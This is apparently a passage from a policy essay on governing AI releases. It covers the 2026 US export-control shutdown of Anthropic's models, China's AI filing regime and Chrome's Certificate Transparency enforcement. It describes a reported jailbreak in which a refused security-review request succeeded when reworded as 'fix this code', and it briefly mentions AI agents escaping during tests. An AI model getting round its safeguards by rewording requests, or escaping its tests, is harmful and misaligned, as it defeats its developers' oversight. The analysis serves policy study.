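- **26 June.** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100.
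- **30 June.** The department lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Export law covers technology as well as goods such as advanced chips. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig warns that such controls can also apply to automated requests from one company's software to another company's model.

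Suppose a Canadian engineer worked for a Texas company whose coding tool ran on Fable 5. Under the order, Anthropic would have needed permission to answer her requests, even if they never left Texas. But Anthropic would have seen only that the requests came from the company's account, and she might not have known which model the tool used.

The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so shutting both models down was the only sure way to comply that evening. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have been able to keep serving customers that could vouch for their users. The lack of notice therefore probably did as much damage as the rule itself.

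The order's legal basis is uncertain. Someone who uses a model online receives its answers but not its weights, so it is debatable whether the developer has exported the model. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland of Bloomberg, notes that the order raised questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the order "facially plausible", meaning that it looks lawful on its face, and said that export controls "really can create a de facto licensing regime". Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes him while comparing the order with the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic, which he considered legally weaker.

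Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic could plausibly have won in court but was in no position to sue, because a lawsuit might have lasted months while its models were offline and it was preparing to go public. The government lifted the controls after eighteen days, so the legal question remains open.

### The reported way around the safeguards

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote publicly that the government had received a warning about a jailbreak. Politico's source said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

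Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says she seems to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. By her account, which Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

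Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

Moussouris concluded that the report should never have led to export controls, and Mowshowitz goes further and writes that there was no jailbreak at all. That overstates the case, because Fable 5 refused a request under one wording, then did similar work under another, and Anthropic later trained a new filter to block the technique. The disagreement is about how serious the bypass was. Fortune (2026) reports that administration officials maintained it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The public evidence favours Anthropic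 on this point, though much of it comes from the company's own tests.

Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the decision, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process. The jailbreak argument is persuasive if the government would act on any jailbreak, and weaker if officials meant to act only on models as capable as Mythos. However, Anthropic says the letter did not explain the concern in any detail.

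### What Anthropic refused to do

The administration has made two accusations against Anthropic, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

The first is that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade the company to do so. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. The two sides' accounts of the conversations differ, but both imply that Anthropic left the models up until the letter came.

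The second accusation, which Sacks made publicly, is that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the first call contained no details of the problem, only the demand to take Fable 5 down. The source is anonymous, but if this account is accurate, Anthropic could hardly have refused to fix the flaw on that call. What Amodei said later that afternoon is harder to establish.

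Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was absurd, believes Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. Withdrawing it voluntarily for a few days would have been much less damaging than what followed, though Anthropic could not have known that. Complying with an unexplained demand might also have encouraged officials to make more.

### The suspicion about China

A different explanation appeared the next day in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). According to one unnamed person, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

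The order's design partly supports this account. A ban on foreign users is an odd response to a jailbreak, since Americans can use one too. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, although Amazon's warning concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. But the government may have used export law because it was the legal tool available, and export law works by restricting foreigners. Officials may also have seen little reason to separate the two models, since they share the same underlying system.

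The way the dispute ended fits the jailbreak explanation better than the China one. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the key to lifting the controls was reassuring the White House that attackers could not easily get around the safeguards. Both explanations could be true, because Albergotti's source said only that China was part of the reason. But the jailbreak has named sources on both sides of the dispute, while the suspicion about China still rests on one anonymous source.

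### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the passage describing what the company had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the two models;
- work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models";
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

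The second promise is the closest the order came to producing a shared protocol. It commits Anthropic to help write common rules, but it names no test the company must run and sets no date. Officials might also cite the word "releases" to argue that launching a future model without consulting them would break the agreement. The department kept the right to reconsider its decision if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to honour its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Reuters. Because the promises are vague, the department has wide discretion to decide that Anthropic has broken one.

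Anthropic says it will give government partners early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It also says it will notify officials of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, provide computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation. The company says these commitments combine existing work with new proposals but doesn't separate the two, so it is impossible to tell how many of them resulted from the order.

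A more immediate result was the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if that account is right, the department had shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts thought highly of.

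Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria, and the Amazon report shows how they would work:

- **Capability gain.** This measures how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. On Anthropic's evidence, it added almost nothing.
- **Breadth.** This measures how many kinds of attack the technique helps with. Anthropic considers this one narrow.
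- **Ease of weaponisation.** This measures how little work an attacker needs to turn the output into an attack. Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps, which points to a lowish score.
- **Discoverability.** This measures how easily someone could find the technique. "Fix this code" is among the most ordinary things a programmer can type, so the score would probably be high.

The overall score would probably be low, which suits Anthropic. The scale could still be useful, because developers and officials had no agreed way to judge the report in June. But a scale that governments are meant to rely on should not be left to the companies whose models it will grade.

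### Why Anthropic had reason to settle

The order made the loss L very large in the condition C ≤ B + p × L. If the two models brought in $10 million a day, 18 days offline would cost $180 million, which is 180 times the maximum fine under California's SB 53. The actual loss would be smaller if some customers switched to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online.

The risk of another shutdown was probably a bigger concern. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) points out that the possibility of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could hinder the sale. If that possibility reduced the company's value by 1%, its owners would lose almost $10 billion. Letting officials test models early costs very little by comparison, especially for a company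 that had already done so for nearly two years.

The 90-minute ultimatum failed. Anthropic did not take the models down in time, perhaps because it doubted that the government would act or thought it could still win the argument. It made its promises only after the government had carried out the threat and could offer to reverse it.

### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began a limited release of its new model, GPT-5.6 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Sam Altman said that, at the government's request, OpenAI would first offer the model as a preview to selected partners the administration had approved.

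OpenAI complied but objected. It said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as Gold quotes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. CNA reports that Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". His distinction is sensible because testing can show whether a model is dangerous, whereas choosing its first customers also lets officials decide which businesses get a head start on their competitors.

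OpenAI accepted these restrictions while agencies were still designing the June order's process for choosing early partners.

Ghaffary and Eastland write that the action against Anthropic affected OpenAI, which limited its release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to take a request seriously. But it might have agreed anyway, because it had asked for mandatory federal testing that same month and was also preparing to sell shares.

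### Later releases

Developers continued to involve the government after the controls ended. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for federal review before releasing it in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 the same month, initially only for American organisations it had vetted. The company said it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article in Azerbaijan's Minval Politika.

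The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it did get Astra. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold it, though nobody has confirmed it. If they are right, American pressure on Anthropic to cooperate on testing has made it cooperate less with Britain. The June order had already angered allies, and the European Commission had warned the United States not to discriminate against its partners.

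No public evidence shows that the June order caused either company to submit a later model for review. The voluntary process existed on paper before the order, and both companies had worked with federal testers since 2024. Anthropic's promise to Lutnick makes a connection more plausible for Anthropic, particularly since the release of Mythos 5.1 followed the same pattern as the partial release in June. But Anthropic had restricted the first version of Mythos in April, before the order.

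### A threat officials kept

The administration has not ruled out using export controls again. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told The Information in October that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. A White House official had earlier named export controls as one possible way to pressure companies.

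Michael's view matters because he is a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, responsible for relations with developers and for how they report incidents. He also said Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. That is hard to reconcile with a demand at 1 p.m. and a letter at 5:21 p.m., unless he was counting from a later refusal.

The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* describes a threat of export controls against companies that don't cooperate with the government. A developer can tell from the June order that the threat is serious, but not what would count as cooperating. It might submit every model early or agree to whatever officials ask, neither of which would necessarily improve its testing.

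The threat also works much better against some developers than others. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on servers it controlled. The same letter might stop a developer of open models from releasing new ones. But as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer has no control over weights it has already published.

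## China's registration of AI services before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public generally has to get it onto a government register first. The American government, by contrast, stepped in when Fable 5 had already been on the market for three days.

The registration rule comes from the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. According to the Library of Congress (2023), a draft would have required a security assessment of every generative AI service for the public. The final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which must also file their algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This wording already applied to recommendation algorithms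 in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules. In practice, the requirement is broad enough that translation tools and coding assistants may need to register, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* by the consultant Sabio.

A company needs a national filing if it offers its own model or runs an unfiled open model on its own servers. If its app only calls a model that already has a filing, it needs a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. Mondaq's legal commentary *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Have Companies Filed Their AI?") notes that no published rule specifies how much a company can retrain a filed model before it needs a new filing.

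### How Apple Intelligence got onto the list

Apple's AI features for the iPhone took the national route. Apple's own test results are not public, but the steps are known.

1. **Self-assessment.** The company tests its service or hires an outside assessor. For each requirement, the report must record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". Under the rules of 2024, a report written in-house needs the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment.
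2. **Local review.** The company applies through the cyberspace office of its province or city, which can ask for more documents. Apple's filing is in the name of a Shanghai subsidiary.
3. **National filing.** Apple Intelligence completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to the technology site IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026).
4. **Public listing.** The regulator published the filing on 15 July along with those of six other phone services, including Huawei's and Samsung's, as 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports. A service must then display the model's name and filing number to its users.

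On 29 September Apple added three filing numbers to the official records of its mainland iPhones. One is for Apple Intelligence and two are for models from Alibaba, whose Qwen model supplies some of the features. A foreign company might need a Chinese supplier because the 2024 rules require a service built on someone else's foundation model to use one that has been through the filing process.

Beijing officials say a filing in their city now takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' news flash *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple may have waited more than a year. Its filing number contains digits that look like a date, 16 June 2025, which may be when the application began, though the digits could mean something else.

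### The questions and the pass marks

The assessment follows a common test. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set it out in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. In November 2025, a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), replaced it as the main reference. Both list the same 31 risks and use the same main pass marks. Chinese developers helped draft them, including all three that missed the Seoul deadline. Zhipu worked on the first document, 01.AI on the second and MiniMax on both.

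The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
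| Violating other people's rights | 7 | privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 |
| Unfit for a sensitive service | 2 | wrong or useless medical answers | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It should update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month.

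Testers then draw random samples:

- **Content.** The model answers at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one such sample and software checks another.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of 300 it should answer.
- **Training data.** People check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and there the pass mark is 98%.

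Suppose that a new chatbot gives bad answers to 130 of the 1,000 content questions and fails with a score of 87%. It passes both refusal tests, refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and only 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%). The engineers retrain it to be more cautious, and bad answers fall to 60, which raises its score to a passing 94%. But it now refuses 27 of the questions it should answer (9%), and the limit is 15 (5%). The national standard counts a model as non-compliant if it fails any one of these tests, so the engineers have to try again.

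Under the 2024 document, a company in this position could submit a report saying it partly met the requirements, with an explanation and a plan for meeting the rest. The document did not guarantee that officials would accept such a report.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, lose 2.5 percentage points and still pass. The company also writes the questions and, if it runs the assessment in-house, marks the answers.

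### Political control and severe risks

The test enforces political censorship as well as safety. A model fails a question if its answer incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity. It also can't pass by refusing all political questions, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The 2024 document also told companies to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The later standard lets each company set the number.

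Much of the rest has counterparts elsewhere. Western companies also try to stop their models from promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, and European law covers privacy, discrimination and copyright.

The overlap with frontier safety testing is very small. The list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, which are central to the European code. A request for help with a weapon might count under terrorism or harm to health, but the company does not have to find out how much its model could help a determined attacker. TC260 told companies to "pay close attention" to long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test questions or pass marks to that advice, and the national standard dropped the chapter containing it. The standard added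 regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

### More registrations, and a campaign against evaders

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had a national filing and 955 apps or functions had a local registration, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These totals count services, so they don't show how many models or companies China has.

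The table shows the additions in each two-month period. The first two rows come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and its follow-up for March and April. The other rows are differences between totals that Mondaq, Sabio and ABC Color report.

| Period in 2026 | New national filings | New local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 |
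| March–April | 72 | 49 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

The pace picked up just after the regulator announced a four-month campaign against AI abuses on 30 April. Its first target was services that had failed to file or register, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The campaign probably explains part of the increase, especially among small apps whose owners had not realised the rule applied to them. But demand was also growing, and China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June.

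In the first phase of China's AI rectification campaign, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes all of them as "removed from cyberspace". The Chinese statement, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), uses a broader verb meaning "dealt with". The total is a poor measure of how many companies had evaded registration, because it also includes products with weak content filters or missing labels, and the regulator gave no separate figure for unregistered ones.

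The second phase dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for AI products that refused to correct violations. Its examples involve pornographic content and harm to children, not failure to register.

Enforcement against unregistered services began before 2026. In Shanghai, officials had 15 large platforms remove unfiled AI products, unauthorised face- and voice-cloning tools and advertising for them. By June 2025 the city's platforms had taken down more than 2,700 agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year in Chinese AI governance. Officials can be more lenient in smaller cases. Mondaq describes an unnamed company that had built a filed model into its app and assumed the model's filing was enough. Local inspectors disagreed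 and told it to complete the procedure.

App stores may matter more than inspectors for enforcing registration. During the campaign, Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI apps had the required filing. These checks can catch an unregistered app before anyone downloads it, without the regulator having to find it first.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026 (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). These services can be listed in the same register, and one of the filings in September and October was for a service that simulates human behaviour.

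### Why companies register

In the condition C ≤ B + p × L, L is the loss of all the revenue a company could earn from the Chinese public. Suppose a chatbot would bring in $60 million a year, testing costs $2 million, and a two-month wait costs $10 million in sales. Registering then costs $12 million in the first year, which is worth paying even without any other benefit if an unregistered chatbot has at least a 20% chance of being shut out for that year. The chance is probably far higher for a phone app whose store checks filings. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but it has to decide to do so, whereas a Chinese service is supposed to stay off the market until its registration is complete.

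This pressure works well on prominent companies. The main phone makers have filed, and Apple accepted a late launch in one of its largest markets. Almost all well-known public services probably comply, but nobody has published a count of all the services that should register, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 both found products that had not registered.

Registration is a heavier burden for foreign companies. Sabio warns that the procedure can affect where a company hosts its model, how its data flows and which Chinese entity operates the service, so a company that leaves the filing until the end may find that its product can't qualify. His firm sells help with entering the Chinese market, which gives him a reason to stress the difficulty, but Apple's reliance on Alibaba is consistent with what he describes.

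It is less clear that registration changes how companies build their models. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the national standard, doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter provisions, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". The doubt seems best founded for training data, because only the company can easily check whether it had permission for each personal record it used, whereas a user can see whether a chatbot discusses a banned subject. Rapid iteration is also a problem for the output tests, because a company may release several versions a year and, under the standard, the company itself reassesses important updates.

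### What stays outside the register

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train and test a model, or a company can give its own staff an AI assistant, without filing it. The American agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, which Chinese registration would not have covered either.

The rule is harder to apply when a supplier sells to businesses. A supplier that installs a model for a factory's own engineers normally falls outside it. But if a business uses a supplier's model to answer shoppers' questions, the service reaches the public and the business may have to register it. Selling access through a programming interface does not in itself exempt the supplier.

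The filing rule has a larger gap for open models. It applies to services, so a developer can publish a model's weights and leave the filing to whoever offers the model to the Chinese public. Use abroad requires no filing. The 2026 campaign listed poor safety management of open models among its targets, and officials took down nine open datasets, but these steps are much weaker than requiring a test before publication.

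China is also beginning to control open-weight releases separately. In October 2026, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said it had registered with the Commerce Ministry for technology exports. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. These controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving China, so a developer could satisfy them without showing that its model is safe to release.

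## How web browsers made certificate companies adopt public logging

China's register works because the state can keep a product off the market. A private firm has similar power if a whole industry reaches its customers through that firm's software. Between 2015 and 2018, Google used its Chrome browser to make the companies that issue website certificates publicly log every new one.

A certificate is a small file that ties a website's address to a cryptographic key, which lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site and encrypt the connection. Certificate companies such as DigiCert and Sectigo issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser maker decides which companies to trust. If Chrome doesn't trust a company, it shows a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site using that company's certificates, so those certificates are almost useless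 to a public website.

Before public logging, a careless certificate company could give a stranger a certificate for google.com, and Google might never find out.

### How the logs work

Certificate Transparency deals with this by putting certificates in public logs that anyone can search. The project's website, Certificate Transparency, describes the process:

1. The website's owner asks a certificate company for a certificate and proves control of the address.
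2. The company makes a draft with all the details of the final certificate, plus a deliberate defect that makes browsers reject it.
3. The company sends the draft to the logs.
4. Each log immediately returns a signed receipt with the time on it. The receipt is a promise to add the certificate to the log, usually within 24 hours.
5. The company puts the receipts into the final certificate and delivers it to the owner.
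6. When someone visits the website, the browser looks for the receipts. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
7. Independent monitoring services read the logs and alert owners to new certificates for their addresses.

The company has to log a draft first because the final certificate must contain the receipts from logging.

A log's operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them. The log converts each certificate into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anything in the certificate changes. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one code is left, and signs that code. Altering an old certificate would change the final code, and the monitors would notice. Checking that a log contains a particular certificate also takes little computation, because it requires only three other codes for a log of eight certificates and 20 for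 a log of about a million.

Logging is a reporting protocol, so its value depends on people reading the reports. It doesn't prevent a company from issuing a bad certificate, and an attacker may use one before anybody spots it.

### A deadline in stages

Google phased in these requirements, starting with extended-validation certificates, for which the certificate company also checks the identity of the organisation behind the website.

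| Date | What Chrome required |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Logging of new extended-validation certificates |
| 1 June 2016 | Logging of all new certificates from one company, Symantec |
| October 2017 | Logging of all new public certificates (postponed) |
| 30 April 2018 | Logging of all public certificates issued after this date |
| About 24 July 2018 | Full-page warnings for most users when a site breaks the April rule |

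Google announced the general rule in October 2016, about a year before it was due to take effect. In April 2017, Chrome engineer Ryan Sleevi postponed it by six months in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (2017). He explained that other browsers were developing their own support for logging, log operators needed time to make their systems more robust, and businesses needed better controls over their certificates. Entrust, a certificate company, called the reason for the delay unclear in *Certificate Transparency Deadline Moved to April 2018* (2017).

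The postponement probably did little harm to Google's credibility. Companies learned of it about six months before the original date, whereas the European Union's delay to its high-risk rules took effect six days before the first duties would have applied. Google also kept to the new date. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* (O'Brien, 2018) confirmed that the deadline had passed and that Chrome 68 would enforce it from July. Certificates issued before the deadline continued to work, so the change did not suddenly break existing websites.

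The evidence suggests certificate companies were ready. Entrust's *Chrome Requires CT After April 2018* (2018) reported in February that they had built logging into their processes. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, began including receipts in all new ones before the deadline, according to JamieWeb's *Let's Encrypt SCTs in Certificates*. Neither source gives an industry-wide figure, but uptake among ordinary public websites must have become almost complete, because a site with a new unlogged certificate would have driven away its Chrome visitors.

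### Symantec's removal

In September 2015, well before the general deadline, Google used the logs to discover a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The certificate came from Thawte, a brand of the major certificate company Symantec. SecurityWeek reported that Chrome's first logging rule already covered it because it was an extended-validation certificate. Symantec said its staff had only been running tests.

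Symantec's first investigation found that it had issued 23 test certificates for web addresses without the owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to explain each failure, undergo an outside security audit and, from June 2016, log every certificate it issued.

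In January 2017 someone posted evidence of more questionable Symantec certificates on a public Mozilla mailing list. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Google's count of wrongly issued certificates rose from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called the larger number "exaggerated and misleading", according to Silicon UK's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate ‘Failures’*. Even by the lower count, this was Symantec's second such failure in two years.

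Symantec had issued too many certificates for Chrome to reject them all at once. In January 2015 they made up more than 30% of all valid certificates. Google worried that a sudden removal would produce so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them. In March 2017 it proposed to reject Symantec's certificates gradually, starting with those valid for the longest periods. Website owners complained that they couldn't tell when their own sites would stop working.

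*Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) describes the final plan, which had simpler dates. An independent partner would issue certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose DigiCert as the partner, then decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding.

- **1 December 2017:** DigiCert's new system was due to take over. Chrome would not accept certificates that Symantec's old system issued after this date.
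- **April 2018:** Chrome 66 rejected certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016.
- **October 2018:** Chrome 70 began rejecting the rest, first for a small percentage of users and then, over several weeks, for everyone.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes Symantec's certificates from before June 2016 as the riskiest. From that month, Symantec had to log all new certificates publicly, which made them much easier for outsiders to examine.

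Symantec (2017) announced that it would receive about $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares for its certificate business. It had paid $1.28 billion for the business in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. The shares may have made up the difference, so Symantec did not necessarily lose money, but it lost its position as one of the largest certificate companies. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017), described the sale as a way out of the feud with Google.

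### Entrust's removal

Entrust got into trouble over a much smaller mistake. In spring 2024, it found that about 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). Industry rules require companies to cancel faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Entrust missed the deadline and, for a time, deliberately kept issuing faulty certificates. After similar incidents in 2020, it had promised to cancel certificates on time.

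Mozilla (2024), the maker of Firefox, considered Entrust's original mistakes relatively minor but its response to them unacceptable. It demanded a report by 7 June that explained the causes, accounted for each delay, compared Entrust's conduct with its 2020 promises, and set measurable targets with dates. Entrust met the deadline, but readers on Mozilla's mailing list were unimpressed. One pointed to an action item that read "Establish cross-functional change control board: Complete" but did not say what the board would decide. Ristić (2024) writes in *Entrust in Trouble* that Entrust later supplied more detail.

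On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, giving Entrust and its customers 138 days' notice. Mozilla followed on 31 July. Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates* (2024) quotes Mozilla as saying that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from those it had made in 2020 and broken. Apple also set a date, and the three cut-offs fell on 11, 15 and 30 November, according to DigiCert's *Entrust Distrust Banner*.

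The logs made Entrust's removal less disruptive than Symantec's. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that Chrome would check the date on the log's receipt and continue to accept older Entrust certificates until they expired. A certificate company can backdate its own certificates, but it can't change the date on a receipt signed by someone else. Symantec's customers had to replace working certificates early, while Entrust's could wait for their normal renewal. The longest certificates then lasted 398 days, so one issued on the last day Chrome allowed could have worked until mid-December 2025.

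Entrust tried to keep its customers by selling them certificates from another company, SSL.com (Cloudflare, 2024). Mozilla supported the arrangement. But in January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo for an undisclosed sum (Entrust, 2025). Sectigo said the purchase doubled its business with large organisations, and by September it had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system. Entrust still sells other products, including private certificates and identity checks.

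Chrome's power got logging adopted throughout the industry, but it didn't make Symantec supervise its partners or Entrust cancel certificates on time. Logging is a small burden for a company and almost none for its customers. Cancelling a certificate forces a paying customer to replace it at short notice. In an earlier incident, eight Entrust customers had resisted, some because they had frozen changes to their systems for the end of the year. Browsers could exclude a company for breaking either kind of rule, but companies may have doubted that browsers would do so over a few late cancellations.

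### Shorter certificates

The industry has since made it easier to remove a certificate company by shortening the life of certificates. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate companies and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a schedule for cutting the maximum life of a public certificate. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

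When Google proposed a nine-month limit on Symantec certificates, it had explained that if a company misbehaved again, every website using it would have to renew within nine months anyway and could switch suppliers then. With a 47-day limit, switching would take less than seven weeks.

The drawback is extra work for website owners, who will have to renew their certificates about eight times a year. Most will need software to do it. Some commenters on Mozilla's list accused Entrust of charging customers extra for such software while promising to encourage its use.

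### Why exclusion worked

Browser makers could see violations in the logs without relying on what Symantec admitted, and the logs held evidence that Symantec's own investigation had missed. They could also carry out the penalty through a software update, without going to court or persuading each website to leave Symantec.

In the condition C ≤ B + p × L, the loss L was a company's entire public certificate business. If that business was worth $950 million to Symantec and logging cost $2 million, a chance of exclusion of about 0.2% was enough to make logging worthwhile. In practice the chance was close to 100%, because Chrome checked every certificate automatically.

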